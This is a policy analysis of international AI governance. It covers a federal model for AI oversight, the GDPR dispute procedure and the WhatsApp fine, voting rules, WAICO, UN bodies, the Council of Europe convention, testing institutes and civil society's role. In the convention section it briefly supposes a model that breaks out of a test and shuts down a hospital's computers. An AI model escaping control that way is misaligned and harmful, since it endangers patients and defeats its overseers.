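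Federalism offers a way to divide the tasks. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some advanced AI systems have become a fourth centre of power in society, alongside people, states and companies. They want to limit that power as the American constitution limits others, by dividing authority between a centre and many local bodies. At the centre, they suggest oversight bodies that can compel companies to hand over evidence, and bans on using AI for certain decisions, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. Locally, communities could refuse an AI system after studying its likely effects, and permission to use AI for decisions would expire unless renewed.

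At the global level, they would coordinate on existential risks, basic rights and technical compatibility, and let countries differ on the rest. This is sensible and fits the problem fairly well, since a model that can help build a weapon threatens everybody, while a country's choice to keep AI out of its own courts mostly affects its residents. A designer can adopt the division without treating AI as a social actor.

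American federalism, however, relies on institutions that do not exist at the global level. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say their proposals assume liberal democracies with market economies, and they leave other political systems to a separate inquiry. A global federation that included China would have to address that question from the start. They also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. To avoid it, they want a small centre with a lot of authority.

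### Which of the 2020 trade-offs still hold

More than two years before the release of ChatGPT, Cihon and colleagues found arguments for and against centralisation, and thought the details of a central body would matter more than centralisation itself. Events since then allow a rough check on their main points.

*Authority.* Without a central body, agreements can conflict. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and it had to be amended to resolve the conflict with climate policy. AI still has no body that could settle such a dispute, so the argument for central authority holds. But Cihon and colleagues add that the WTO, the IMF and the World Bank had American support and may simply have given American power an institutional form. A central AI agency without that support would look much weaker.

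The cost of taking part has become a stronger argument for centralisation. In 2026, an organisation that wanted to follow AI diplomacy had to cover a summit in India, the UN's dialogue and the Bridgetown meeting, among others. Most NGOs can't afford that, though large companies can.

Central institutions take longer to set up than informal arrangements. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. The Council of Europe's AI convention has also been slow, although the states that drafted it had much in common. Even a small group of similar states may move slowly if its members insist on a treaty that each must ratify.

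A central body can be brittle, because it may fail to adapt or a powerful interest may capture it. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 influenza pandemic. One agency is easier to lobby than twenty, though only rich lobbyists can reach all twenty. The public failure of a flagship AI agency could also discredit better proposals, but no such agency exists, so this fear is untested. The danger is greatest for an agency with many tasks, because one failure would affect all of them. Designers can reduce it with clauses that make rules expire, regular renegotiation and a structure that lets members add tasks one at a time.

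Agreements with many members seldom have strict rules. Negotiators gave the Paris climate agreement few legal obligations so that the US president could join without Senate approval, but the United States later left. AI governance has followed the same pattern, with a UN dialogue that is open to every government but not binding.

Forum shopping can save a project, as it did with the Global Partnership on AI. Canada and France proposed an international AI panel in 2018, the United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, and its supporters took it to the OECD. Changing forums can also stall a project, if a state moves the subject to a body that has no power to act. Strong states are better at forum shopping. Rich countries, for example, moved intellectual property from one organisation to another until it reached the WTO, over the protests of developing countries.

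Cihon and colleagues correctly predicted that fragmentation would persist. They could not tell whether the separate AI bodies would organise themselves or come into conflict, and that is still unclear. The Global Partnership now works within the OECD, which reduces duplication, but the arrival of WAICO has added to it.

Together, these points favour a central body for a few closely related tasks and a looser arrangement for the rest. They have little bearing on federations, which try to combine local enforcement with common decisions. The best evidence on federations comes from European privacy law.

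### How Europe's privacy regulators bind one another

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in all member states and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, but national regulators enforce it. They cooperate through a joint board, which can settle their disputes. The European Data Protection Board's *Article 65 FAQ* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. One national regulator takes the lead in a cross-border case. It investigates the company, shares what it finds and writes a draft decision.
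2. The other regulators concerned have four weeks to object, and they must give reasons. If nobody objects, the lead regulator can adopt its draft.
3. If the lead regulator accepts an objection, it circulates a new draft and the others have two weeks to respond. If it rejects the objection, it has to refer the dispute to the board.
4. The board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months in a complex case. If it fails, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority, and the chair breaks a tie.
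5. The lead regulator then has at most a month to issue a final decision that carries out the board's ruling.
6. A regulator that thinks the ruling is unlawful has two months to challenge it before the EU's court.

The change of majority in step 4 is useful because it lets a little over a third of the members delay a decision for two months but not block it permanently. This gives them a reason to bargain during those two months.

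### From a draft fine of €30–50 million to €225 million

For example, on 10 December 2018 the Irish regulator opened an inquiry into whether WhatsApp, Facebook's messaging service, had told people clearly enough what it did with their data. The inquiry covered users and non-users whose phone numbers WhatsApp processed when their friends uploaded contact lists. Ireland led the inquiry because WhatsApp's European company is in Dublin.

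The Irish regulator sent its draft decision to the other regulators on 24 December 2020, two years after starting the case. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021), the draft found serious violations and proposed a fine of €30–50 million. Eight regulators objected: those of France, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Portugal, and two from Germany, one federal and one from the state of Baden-Württemberg.

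The German federal regulator called the fine "hardly noticeable" for a company of Facebook's size. The case concerned about 326 million users and 125 million non-users, so even €50 million came to only 11 cents a person. Germany feared other companies would conclude that they could ignore the law cheaply. WhatsApp answered that a company's turnover mattered only for calculating the legal maximum and should play no part in setting a fine below it.

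In April 2021 the Irish regulator offered compromises. Italy withdrew one objection, but no single compromise satisfied everyone, and on 3 June Ireland referred the dispute to the board. The board ruled on 28 July. It decided that:

- WhatsApp had broken more provisions than Ireland had found.
- Turnover could count in setting the fine itself, and the relevant figure was that of the whole Facebook group.
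- The proposed fine was too low to deter, and Ireland had to set a higher one.
- WhatsApp should have three months to comply instead of six.

The board did not accept every objection. It found no proof for Hungary and Italy's claim that WhatsApp had broken the law on purpose. It also rejected a German claim that WhatsApp had processed non-users' data unlawfully, because the file contained too little evidence.

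The board left the exact amount of the fine to the Irish regulator. After reassessing the case, the regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million (Data Protection Commission, *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*), four and a half times the top of the range it had first proposed.

The case shows that a federation can overrule the regulator closest to a company, which addresses the main worry about leaving AI enforcement to the states that host the developers. It doesn't show how often this happens, or that a bigger fine changes what companies do. The Irish investigation took two years and the talks among regulators another five months, while the board needed only eight weeks. An AI federation that worked at this speed could punish a developer, but to stop an attack in progress it would need a way to issue temporary orders. The GDPR's urgent procedure lets a regulator take provisional measures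 on its own territory for up to three months, but AI would probably need a procedure that works in days and across borders.

### What a global federation would lack

WhatsApp also asked the EU's General Court to annul the board's decision. In December 2022 the judges refused to hear the case, holding that WhatsApp could challenge only the Irish fine, in an Irish court. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, reversed this on 10 February 2026 in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026). It held that the board's ruling affected WhatsApp directly because it bound the national regulators and left them no discretion. More than four years after the fine, the case went back to the General Court, which still had to decide whether WhatsApp had broken the rules.

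WhatsApp called the board an "unelected authority" and welcomed the chance to hold it to account, according to The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026). The complaint has some merit, because a vote among officials from other countries can cost a company hundreds of millions of euros, and the company needs somewhere to contest it.

A global AI federation would have no such court. A developer could sue its own regulator at home, but judges in California and in Beijing might read the same joint decision in opposite ways, and no higher court could settle the disagreement. In the EU, the European Commission can also sue a member state for breaking EU law, and the court can fine it, but no institution could do that to the United States or China.

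EU regulators also have the advantage of applying a single law, so they don't have to settle whose rules apply before deciding whether a company broke them. A member state that dislikes a privacy decision has good reason to stay, because it would lose far more by leaving the EU than by accepting the decision. A global federation would offer its members little besides cooperation on AI, so leaving would be easier.

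A treaty could replace part of this by setting up a panel of arbitrators and requiring members' national courts to enforce its rulings, as many states already do for commercial arbitration. But such a panel lasts only as long as the strongest members want it. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A more modest federation could do without a court and rely on the other members to act against a regulator that ignores a joint decision, for example by withdrawing that regulator's certification. Like the money-laundering grey list, though, this would mostly burden small countries.

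### Who could block a decision

Voting rules determine who holds power in a federation. Suppose all 193 UN members had joined one, and their regulators had to vote on whether to order the American regulator to suspend a US company's model. If every regulator voted, the decision would need two-thirds of the votes, unless the rule was consensus.

The UN projects a world population of about 8.3 billion in 2026, including 1.48 billion people in India, 1.41 billion in China and 350 million in the United States. Computing capacity is harder to measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the capacity in a large sample of AI computing clusters and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. These shares may have changed since then, but only a large change would alter the result below.

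| Rule | What a decision needs | Who could block it | Could the United States block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No member objects | Any one state | Yes |
| One state, one vote | 129 of 193 states | Any 65 states | No |
| Double majority | 129 states that together have two-thirds of the world's people | Any 65 states, or India and China together | No |
| Votes weighted by computing capacity | Two-thirds of total capacity | The United States | Yes, and it could also pass any decision alone |

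Consensus protects the United States by letting it block any order it opposes, but it gives the same veto to every other member, including Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 inhabitants. Consensus may still work for technical standards that members are free to ignore.

Under one state, one vote, blocking a decision would take 65 votes. The United States and the 27 EU countries would have only 28 together, and the 38 members of the OECD would also fall short. Africa's 54 states would need 11 allies. The 65 least populous countries could block a decision on their own, although they have only about 1% of the world's people.

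Under a double majority, small states could no longer pass a decision opposed by countries with most of the world's people, but 65 of them could still block one. India and China, with about 35% of the world's people, would gain a joint veto. EU governments usually need 55% of states and 65% of the population to pass a law. That slightly lower population threshold would leave India and China just short of a veto, so they would need a third country. Neither threshold would help the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people.

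Weighting votes by computing capacity goes to the other extreme, because the United States could reject the order against its own company and impose orders on everybody else. Weighting by AI investment would have much the same effect. Kerry and colleagues cite estimates of total investment of $763 billion for the United States, $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France and Germany combined. If votes depended on capacity, the members would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in another country counts towards the United States or the host country, and every state could gain influence by building more of what the federation is supposed to oversee.

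The members could bar a country from voting on its own companies. With the United States excluded, China would hold 60% of the remaining capacity and could block the order alone, or let it pass as a favour to one of its own developers. Under one state, one vote, the same exclusion would change little.

A mixed rule looks more workable. A decision could require the support of members with two-thirds of computing capacity and a simple majority of states. The United States would keep its veto but would need 96 other countries to pass anything, so it could not control the federation alone. But the American regulator in this example could still protect the American company. The members might accept this veto for orders against a single developer and use one state, one vote for duties such as incident reporting, where a veto would do more harm.

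They could also adopt the European deadline. If the regulators had not reached a two-thirds majority after two months, 97 of 193 votes would be enough, and blocking a decision would take 97 states instead of 65. That would make the federation more decisive but also riskier for any large state to join. A government that expected to lose could leave before the vote.

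## Checking what today's international AI bodies can do

A government invited to join an AI body, or an NGO deciding whether to lobby one, can learn most of what it needs from the founding text. Press coverage is less reliable. When the Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature, JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) described it as "legally binding", but two years later the convention still had too few ratifications to bind anyone.

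Six questions bring out most of what matters in such a text:

1. Who belongs? Check who may join, who has joined, and whether enough states have ratified for the text to be in force.
2. Who decides? Read the voting rule together with the distribution of votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* includes an organisation in which the EU has 45% of the votes and no other member has more than about 10%. Many issues there need unanimity, and on those the EU's extra votes are worth nothing.
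3. What information must members give? A duty to report incidents is worth much more than an invitation to share good practice.
4. What follows a breach? Somebody must have the power to find that a member broke the rules, and the text should set out what happens next.
5. Who pays? A body that lives on donations may lose its programme when a donor loses interest.
6. Who outside government has standing? They might have a vote, observer status, a right to complain or only an email address for comments.

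The verbs in a treaty also matter, because "shall" normally creates a duty while "may" leaves a choice. But a duty to promote cooperation is almost impossible to break, since one seminar a year would satisfy it. A duty to report every serious incident within three days is more useful because a missing or late report would clearly break it.

### WAICO has signatories but is not yet in force

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and it had 29 signatures within a year, which is fast for a new international organisation. The first signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent organisation outside the UN.

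At least five of the eight countries that followed only signed the agreement, though SESEC describes all eight as "acceding". In treaty law, accession binds a state in a single step, without a separate ratification. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. By November, China counted 38 founding members. UN population figures suggest the first 37 have about 40% of the world's people, below the Chinese estimate of nearly half that SESEC cites.

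The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China was the first to do so, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. That left two more ratifications, and until they are made, the organisation that the "founding members" joined does not legally exist.

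The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) examined the agreement article by article. Any state may apply to join, and the Council, made up of the member states, approves applications. The Council meets in plenary session at least once a year, elects a chair and makes decisions, which a Secretariat carries out. Each session needs a quorum of two-thirds of the members. The Council first seeks consensus, and if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

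With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would pass a decision if all 26 voted. No member has a veto, so the others could outvote China. Few would want to, though, because China hosts the headquarters and will probably provide much of what the organisation offers.

The low threshold for entry into force could also let very few states decide for the whole organisation. If only three had ratified, two would make a quorum. A single vote, which Magliveras suggests would then be enough, could carry a decision only if the other member abstained, because two-thirds of two rounds up to two. The concern about so few states deciding is still sound, because the Council has yet to adopt its rules of procedure and financial regulations, and a handful of states may have written them before others ratify.

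WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Article 3 of the agreement gives it six functions:

- matching supply and demand for AI among its members
- helping countries build their AI capacity
- aligning members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards
- supporting joint science and open-source software
- promoting global AI governance, in step with the UN's work
- cooperating with other international organisations

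None of these functions involves testing a model, inspecting a developer or auditing a member's regulator. A government could keep quiet about a serious AI accident without neglecting any of them. Magliveras thinks WAICO might still produce binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty, but members would have to interpret its alignment and coordination function very broadly.

WAICO's financial rules are more concrete. Members pay annual contributions on a scale that follows the Universal Postal Union's, which sorts countries into ten classes and adds another for the least developed. WAICO may also earn money from joint projects and accept contributions from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these gifts, and they must not distort the organisation's purposes. A member may leave with a year's notice but must still pay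 what it owes.

A company can help fund WAICO, but an NGO has no clear right to observe its work. According to SESEC's summary of the agreement, the Council may grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, a rule that doesn't cover NGOs. The Council can also set up working groups and subsidiary bodies, and it might invite NGOs to those, but only at its discretion. NGOs that want a say in WAICO should press the Council to include a role for NGOs in its rules of procedure before it adopts them.

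SESEC lists three priorities for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO): building AI capacity in developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. Veronika Blablová writes in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that WAICO seems mostly to group together projects that China already runs with individual countries. President Xi Jinping has promised training, regional cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings.

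WAICO could have a lot of influence this way without compelling anybody. Blablová suggests that standards may spread through infrastructure and AI models more than through documents. A ministry that sends its staff to Shanghai for training and builds its services on a Chinese model will probably adopt some of the testing practices that come with them. In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an NGO that defends free expression, expects similar influence and fears that it will make state control of information seem normal. Blablová also thinks WAICO could encourage more rigorous safety testing of Chinese models, which would be a benefit. These are all forecasts, since WAICO has barely started.

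### A stronger organisation with the same name

Readers who search for WAICO may also find a proposal by the legal scholar Jianyun Huang for a "World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization", published eight days after the signing in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). Huang starts from China's initiative but describes what such an organisation should become, and most of that design is missing from the agreement that governments signed.

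Huang's organisation would set binding standards for high-risk AI, including rules for safety testing. It would monitor compliance and settle disputes, and a separate facility would evaluate frontier models. A technology fund and shared computing power would help poorer members. A civil society advisory council would give affected communities, developers and governments an equal voice. The real WAICO is also an intergovernmental body with a civilian scope and a concern for developing countries, but it has no monitoring, no evaluation facility and no such council.

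Even in Huang's version, civil society would have an equal voice only in giving advice. Governments would still take the decisions.

The proposal is most useful in explaining how to get from one version to the other. Huang recommends a framework convention that states only general aims, followed by protocols that add duties one at a time. WAICO's members could try something similar, for instance by negotiating a separate protocol on incident reporting that only willing members would join. Huang argues that institutions help states trust one another's commitments, but says little about why the states that host leading developers would agree to be monitored.

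### What the UN resolution created

The UN General Assembly set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025 and limited both to non-military AI.

Each year the Panel produces a summary report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the Panel can report that a certain safeguard often fails, but it cannot tell governments to ban models that rely on that safeguard. The report draws on existing research. The resolution gives the Panel no right to see a company's unpublished test results, so it knows only what developers publish or choose to share about the newest models.

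The Panel's members go through three steps:

1. The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates.
2. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people, with a balance of expertise, regions and gender. No more than two may have the same nationality or the same employer, and UN staff are not eligible.
3. The General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and must disclose conflicts of interest.

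The UN General Assembly approved the Panel's first 40 members on 12 February 2026 by an overwhelming majority, over strong objections from the United States, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The vote is a small example of how one state, one vote works in practice. The United States could not stop the Panel despite having the most computing capacity of any country, and the majority had no power to make US companies answer the Panel's questions.

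Once the Panel is in place, its report does not need line-by-line approval from governments, unlike reports at the IPCC. Governments therefore have less chance to soften the report, but they can disown it more easily.

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside an existing UN event. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, summarise the discussion. They also consult governments on common priorities for AI governance, which will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

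The Dialogue's first session took place in July 2026. Its formal product is the co-chairs' summary, and no government took on a legal duty. Magliveras sharply criticizes the UN's work on AI for having little substance and no discussion of a treaty. This criticism is fair to the Dialogue but too harsh on the Panel, which needs freedom to publish more than it needs legal force. Money may be a bigger constraint, because the resolution requires the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources.

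### What the Council of Europe convention covers

The Council of Europe convention is the only text here with detailed duties for states. Under Article 3, these duties apply in full to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the convention's obligations to them directly or deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures".

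The convention covers, for example, a welfare office that uses software to pick out claims for fraud investigation, and any contractor that runs the software. But if a private bank uses similar software to refuse loans, its customers get whatever protection their government has decided on.

The convention has three exemptions. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

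The research exemption matters most for frontier AI. A developer that trained a powerful model but had not yet made it available could largely escape the convention. If the model broke out of a test and shut down a hospital's computers, the exception for harmful testing would probably apply, but only after the harm had happened.

Within this scope, states must adopt measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. They must give people a way to complain when an AI system seriously affects their rights. They must also assess and reduce risks, consider whether to ban some uses, and have an independent domestic oversight mechanism. The convention leaves the details to each state, so a country with strong laws might need to change little, and one with weak laws could argue that a modest reform was enough.

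A Conference of the Parties, made up of a representative from each party, is meant to monitor how the convention is carried out. It can recommend how to interpret the convention, consider amendments, help parties settle disputes and hold public hearings. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and regularly after that. The Conference has no inspectors and cannot impose fines. If one state thinks another has broken the convention, the two are supposed to negotiate or find another peaceful solution.

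People who suffer harm cannot take a case to the Conference. In the Council's 46 member states, they may be able to go to the European Court of Human Rights if an AI decision violated a right that the European Convention on Human Rights protects. Nobody can bring a case there against the United States or Japan, which have signed the AI convention but are not members of the Council.

The Council pays for most of this from its own budget, and non-member parties also contribute. Civil society groups helped draft the convention, but it doesn't guarantee them a seat at the Conference.

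The convention takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after its fifth ratification. Four ratifications were still missing in late October. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the convention could not bind anyone before 1 April 2027. The EU is the party with the least to change, because its AI Act already imposes stricter duties on many of the same systems.

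### The network of testing institutes

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which launched in San Francisco in November 2024, renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The new name omits the word "safety" and describes a narrower, more technical job.

The network's ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only one that has also signed the WAICO agreement. The network has a mission statement instead of a treaty. Members decide by agreement, pay their own costs and choose what to share.

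What they have produced together is a series of joint tests:

- In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They looked at general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages, partly to see whether separate teams would get the same results.
- In early 2025 a larger group tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The teams also used an AI model to grade the answers and found that people still had to check its grades.
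- In mid-2025 members tested AI agents, which can use software and carry out tasks on their own. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive data, and the United Kingdom led the work on cybersecurity.

This is useful groundwork for mutual recognition, in which one regulator accepts another's tests as its own. If two institutes get different scores for the same model, neither government has much reason to trust the other's approval.

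The tests are weaker evidence that the network could oversee frontier developers. The first two exercises used models that anybody could download, so the institutes did not need a company's permission. Some national institutes have tested models before release, but under voluntary agreements with the developers. The network itself has no right to access models, and it cannot make a member publish a bad result.

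### Who can compel whom

| | WAICO | UN Scientific Panel | UN Global Dialogue | Council of Europe convention | Network of institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs? | 38 founding signatories; open to all states | 40 experts | All UN members | 21 signatories; only the EU has ratified | Ten founding members |
| Who decides? | Council, by consensus or a two-thirds vote | The experts | Nobody; co-chairs summarise | Each party at home; the Conference recommends | Members, by agreement |
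| What must members report? | Nothing among its six functions | Conflicts of interest | Nothing | What they have done to apply the convention | Nothing |
| What follows a breach? | No penalty among its six functions | Does not apply | Does not apply | Negotiation between the parties | Nothing |
| Who pays? | Members, plus approved gifts and project income | UN, from existing resources | UN, from existing resources | Council of Europe and non-member parties | Each member |
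| Who else has standing? | Observer states and intergovernmental organisations | Anyone may apply to be a member | Companies and civil society may contribute | Stakeholders, at public hearings | Nobody by right |
| In force? | No, as of 9 November 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, as of late October 2026 | Needs no ratification |

None of these bodies can order a developer or force a state to act, although two of the texts would create legal duties once in force. WAICO's members would have to pay their contributions. Parties to the Council of Europe convention would have to bring their laws into line with it and report on what they had done. A party that failed to do so would be breaking international law, and the likely consequence would be criticism from the other parties.

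The power to compel developers comes from national and EU law. Under the AI Act, for example, the European Commission can demand information from companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, and can fine them if they refuse. The Commission's AI Office represents the EU in the network of institutes, but the other members cannot use the Commission's powers.

Suppose Kenya's government hears that an American company is about to release a model that is very good at breaking into banks, and wants to see the safety tests first. Kenya is unusually well connected: it belongs to the UN and the network, and has signed the WAICO agreement. The Scientific Panel could tell it what researchers have published about similar models. Kenya could raise the matter in a speech at the next Dialogue, which might be months away. WAICO could offer training for Kenya's bank regulators, but the United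 States is not a member. The American institute might have tested the model and might be willing to talk, if its agreement with the company allowed that. Otherwise Kenya would have to ask the company, which could refuse.

If the developer were Chinese, its home state and Kenya would both be in WAICO, so Kenya could raise the problem in the Council once the agreement was in force. But WAICO's listed functions would not require China to hand over the tests.

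## What civil society has done in AI forums, and with what effect

A founding text shows what rights NGOs and other outside groups have on paper. What they achieve can be judged from actual negotiations, by looking at who got in, at what stage, what they asked for and what changed in the text or decision. Attendance figures and open letters show most of this. It is much harder to establish whether anybody's arguments changed the result, and both the groups and the governments that invite them have reasons to exaggerate the groups' influence.

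### Why a matching text proves little

A match between an NGO's request and a summit's final declaration does not prove that the NGO influenced the text. If an NGO asks for a mention of child protection and the declaration includes one, the NGO may have persuaded the negotiators. But forty governments may have wanted the same sentence, or the negotiators may have copied it from an older UN text. Experienced NGOs also learn what negotiators will accept and ask for that, so many of their requests match the final text but few change it. It is just as easy to underestimate influence, because a group whose demands all failed may still have stopped a government from inserting something worse.

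Drafting records would resolve some of the uncertainty about NGOs' influence. If negotiators published every dated draft and the comments they received, readers could check whether a sentence appeared after an NGO proposed it and whether anyone else had proposed it first. Written reasons for accepting or rejecting each comment would help even more.

Even a full record would miss some influence. A company's phone call to a minister would not appear in it. An NGO can also advise its own government or join the national delegation, as the researcher Federica Marconi recommends in the CIVICUS interview *Powerful states view AI governance as a tool*. The NGO's idea would then appear in the record as the government's.

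### The Council of Europe's closed drafting group

The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated the AI convention between 2022 and 2024. NGOs had observer status on the committee, and the Council says 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry took part. In January 2023, however, the committee handed the drafting to a smaller group that only potential parties to the treaty could join. Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for this because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to outsiders. Observers could still comment at plenary meetings, but by then governments had already worked through the text in private.

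The groups wanted the convention to bind private companies as strictly as public authorities, and they opposed a blanket exemption for national security. They lost on both points. An early draft had covered both public and private actors, but the final text lets each state decide how to deal with most companies and exempts activities that protect national security.

The timing doesn't prove that excluding NGOs from the negotiations made the treaty narrower. Several governments, including the American one, wanted a narrower treaty and could have insisted on it with NGOs in the room. They would have had to defend their position in front of critics, which might have changed the text a little or might have led them to bargain outside the meetings. Diplomats often argue that negotiators make concessions more easily in private, and the United States did sign the treaty.

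### Three summits

The British government invited a few research and advocacy groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, to the Bletchley summit in November 2023, but left out many more. On 30 October, over 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, published a letter complaining that the summit sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI. They wanted the summit to deal with harms that were already happening, such as people losing jobs or loans because of an algorithm.

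The Bletchley Declaration mentions bias, privacy and human rights, but this is weak evidence that the letter influenced it. Governments published the declaration on the summit's opening day, two days after the letter, and must have agreed most of the wording before then. The groups attending the summit were also too late to change the text, so any influence they had came earlier, through contacts with officials.

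France consulted earlier, before the Paris summit of February 2025. The organisers worked with NGOs and universities to collect views from more than 10,000 members of the public and about 200 experts and organisations. Some 60 countries then signed a statement that put no binding limits on companies but covered inclusion, the environment and AI's effects on work, all of which many of these groups had asked for. But the French government had already built its programme around public-interest AI and the future of work, so it needed little persuading.

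Civil society groups also have different priorities, so talking about what "civil society" wanted from Paris is misleading. The Future of Life Institute, an NGO that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, thought the statement far too weak on safety, but a labour rights group could have been fairly happy with the same text.

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 had a clearer effect on civil society's own plans than on any official text. A network called Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) prepared submissions to the UN Global Dialogue during and after the summit, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which co-leads the network, has both technology companies and NGOs as members. The summit was a useful place for groups to prepare for the UN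 Dialogue in Geneva, but many could not afford to attend. CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* lists travel costs and strict visa rules among the barriers that keep Global South groups out of the summits and the UN Dialogue.

### A permanent channel at the OECD

Unlike the summits, the OECD has a standing advisory body for civil society, the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council, which grew out of a 2008 ministerial meeting in Seoul. It brings NGOs and academics into the work of the OECD's committee on digital policy, where business, trade unions and the internet's technical community also have advisory bodies. Its members don't need a new invitation each year and can comment on documents while officials are still writing them, but governments make the decisions.

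The OECD's AI principles of 2019 are the best test of this channel. An expert group of more than 50 people, including some from civil society, met between September 2018 and February 2019 to prepare proposals. Governments then negotiated the text and adopted it in May.

In October 2018, while the experts were at work, a coalition called The Public Voice published the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*. The coalition asked for transparency, accountability and fairness, and for bans on secret profiling and on governments giving each citizen a general-purpose score. It also said that an institution should have to shut down an AI system it can no longer control.

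The OECD principles include transparency, accountability and fairness, and say that people harmed by an AI system's decision should be able to challenge it. They contain no bans. The coalition may deserve some credit for the parts that match its demands, but by 2018 transparency and accountability appeared in almost every list of AI principles, including those that companies wrote for themselves. A ban would have been stronger evidence of the coalition's influence, because few governments were asking for the bans it wanted.

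### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act, had the most open drafting process of these cases. It had nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, NGOs and academics. Independent experts wrote the text. They published three drafts for comment between November 2024 and March 2025, and released the final version in July 2025.

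NGOs still had less access to the drafting than companies did. The experts who chaired it held separate workshops with the companies that build the models, on the grounds that the code was meant for those companies. NGOs could send written comments and speak in working groups with hundreds of members, which made it much harder for them to argue over a clause.

Because the drafts are public, one can follow a single demand through them. Many NGOs wanted developers to assess whether their models could cause large-scale discrimination. The first two drafts included this among the main risks to assess. The third moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. NGOs protested, and so did members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act. The final code does not include discrimination among the four risks that every developer of the most advanced models must assess,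 but it does require these developers to consider fundamental rights when they look for other serious risks.

Comparing successive drafts gives better evidence than comparing one request with one final text. The text changed between March and July in the direction the NGOs wanted. The drafts don't show whose protest mattered, and the parliamentarians probably had more leverage than the NGOs. Nor do they explain why discrimination lost its place in the third draft. A published reason for each change would have explained that and shown how far the companies' workshops had influenced the text.

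### Who took part in the UN Global Dialogue

The UN Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at over 3,000 people. Delegations came from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers attended, and over 1,000 other organisations took part. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) and *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), both give a figure of more than 4,200 participants. The larger figure may include people who registered but did not attend, or visitors to the other AI meetings in Geneva that week.

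None of these figures gives the share of NGOs. The 1,000 organisations include companies, universities, technical bodies and international organisations, so NGOs could have made up half of them or a tenth. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together, Multistakeholder Convening on AI Governance* reports that 70 of the 180 attendees at a related event, which GNI and its partners convened, came from civil society, 19 from governments and 17 from industry. Civil society was well represented there partly because it had helped send the invitations, so its share at the Dialogue was probably lower.

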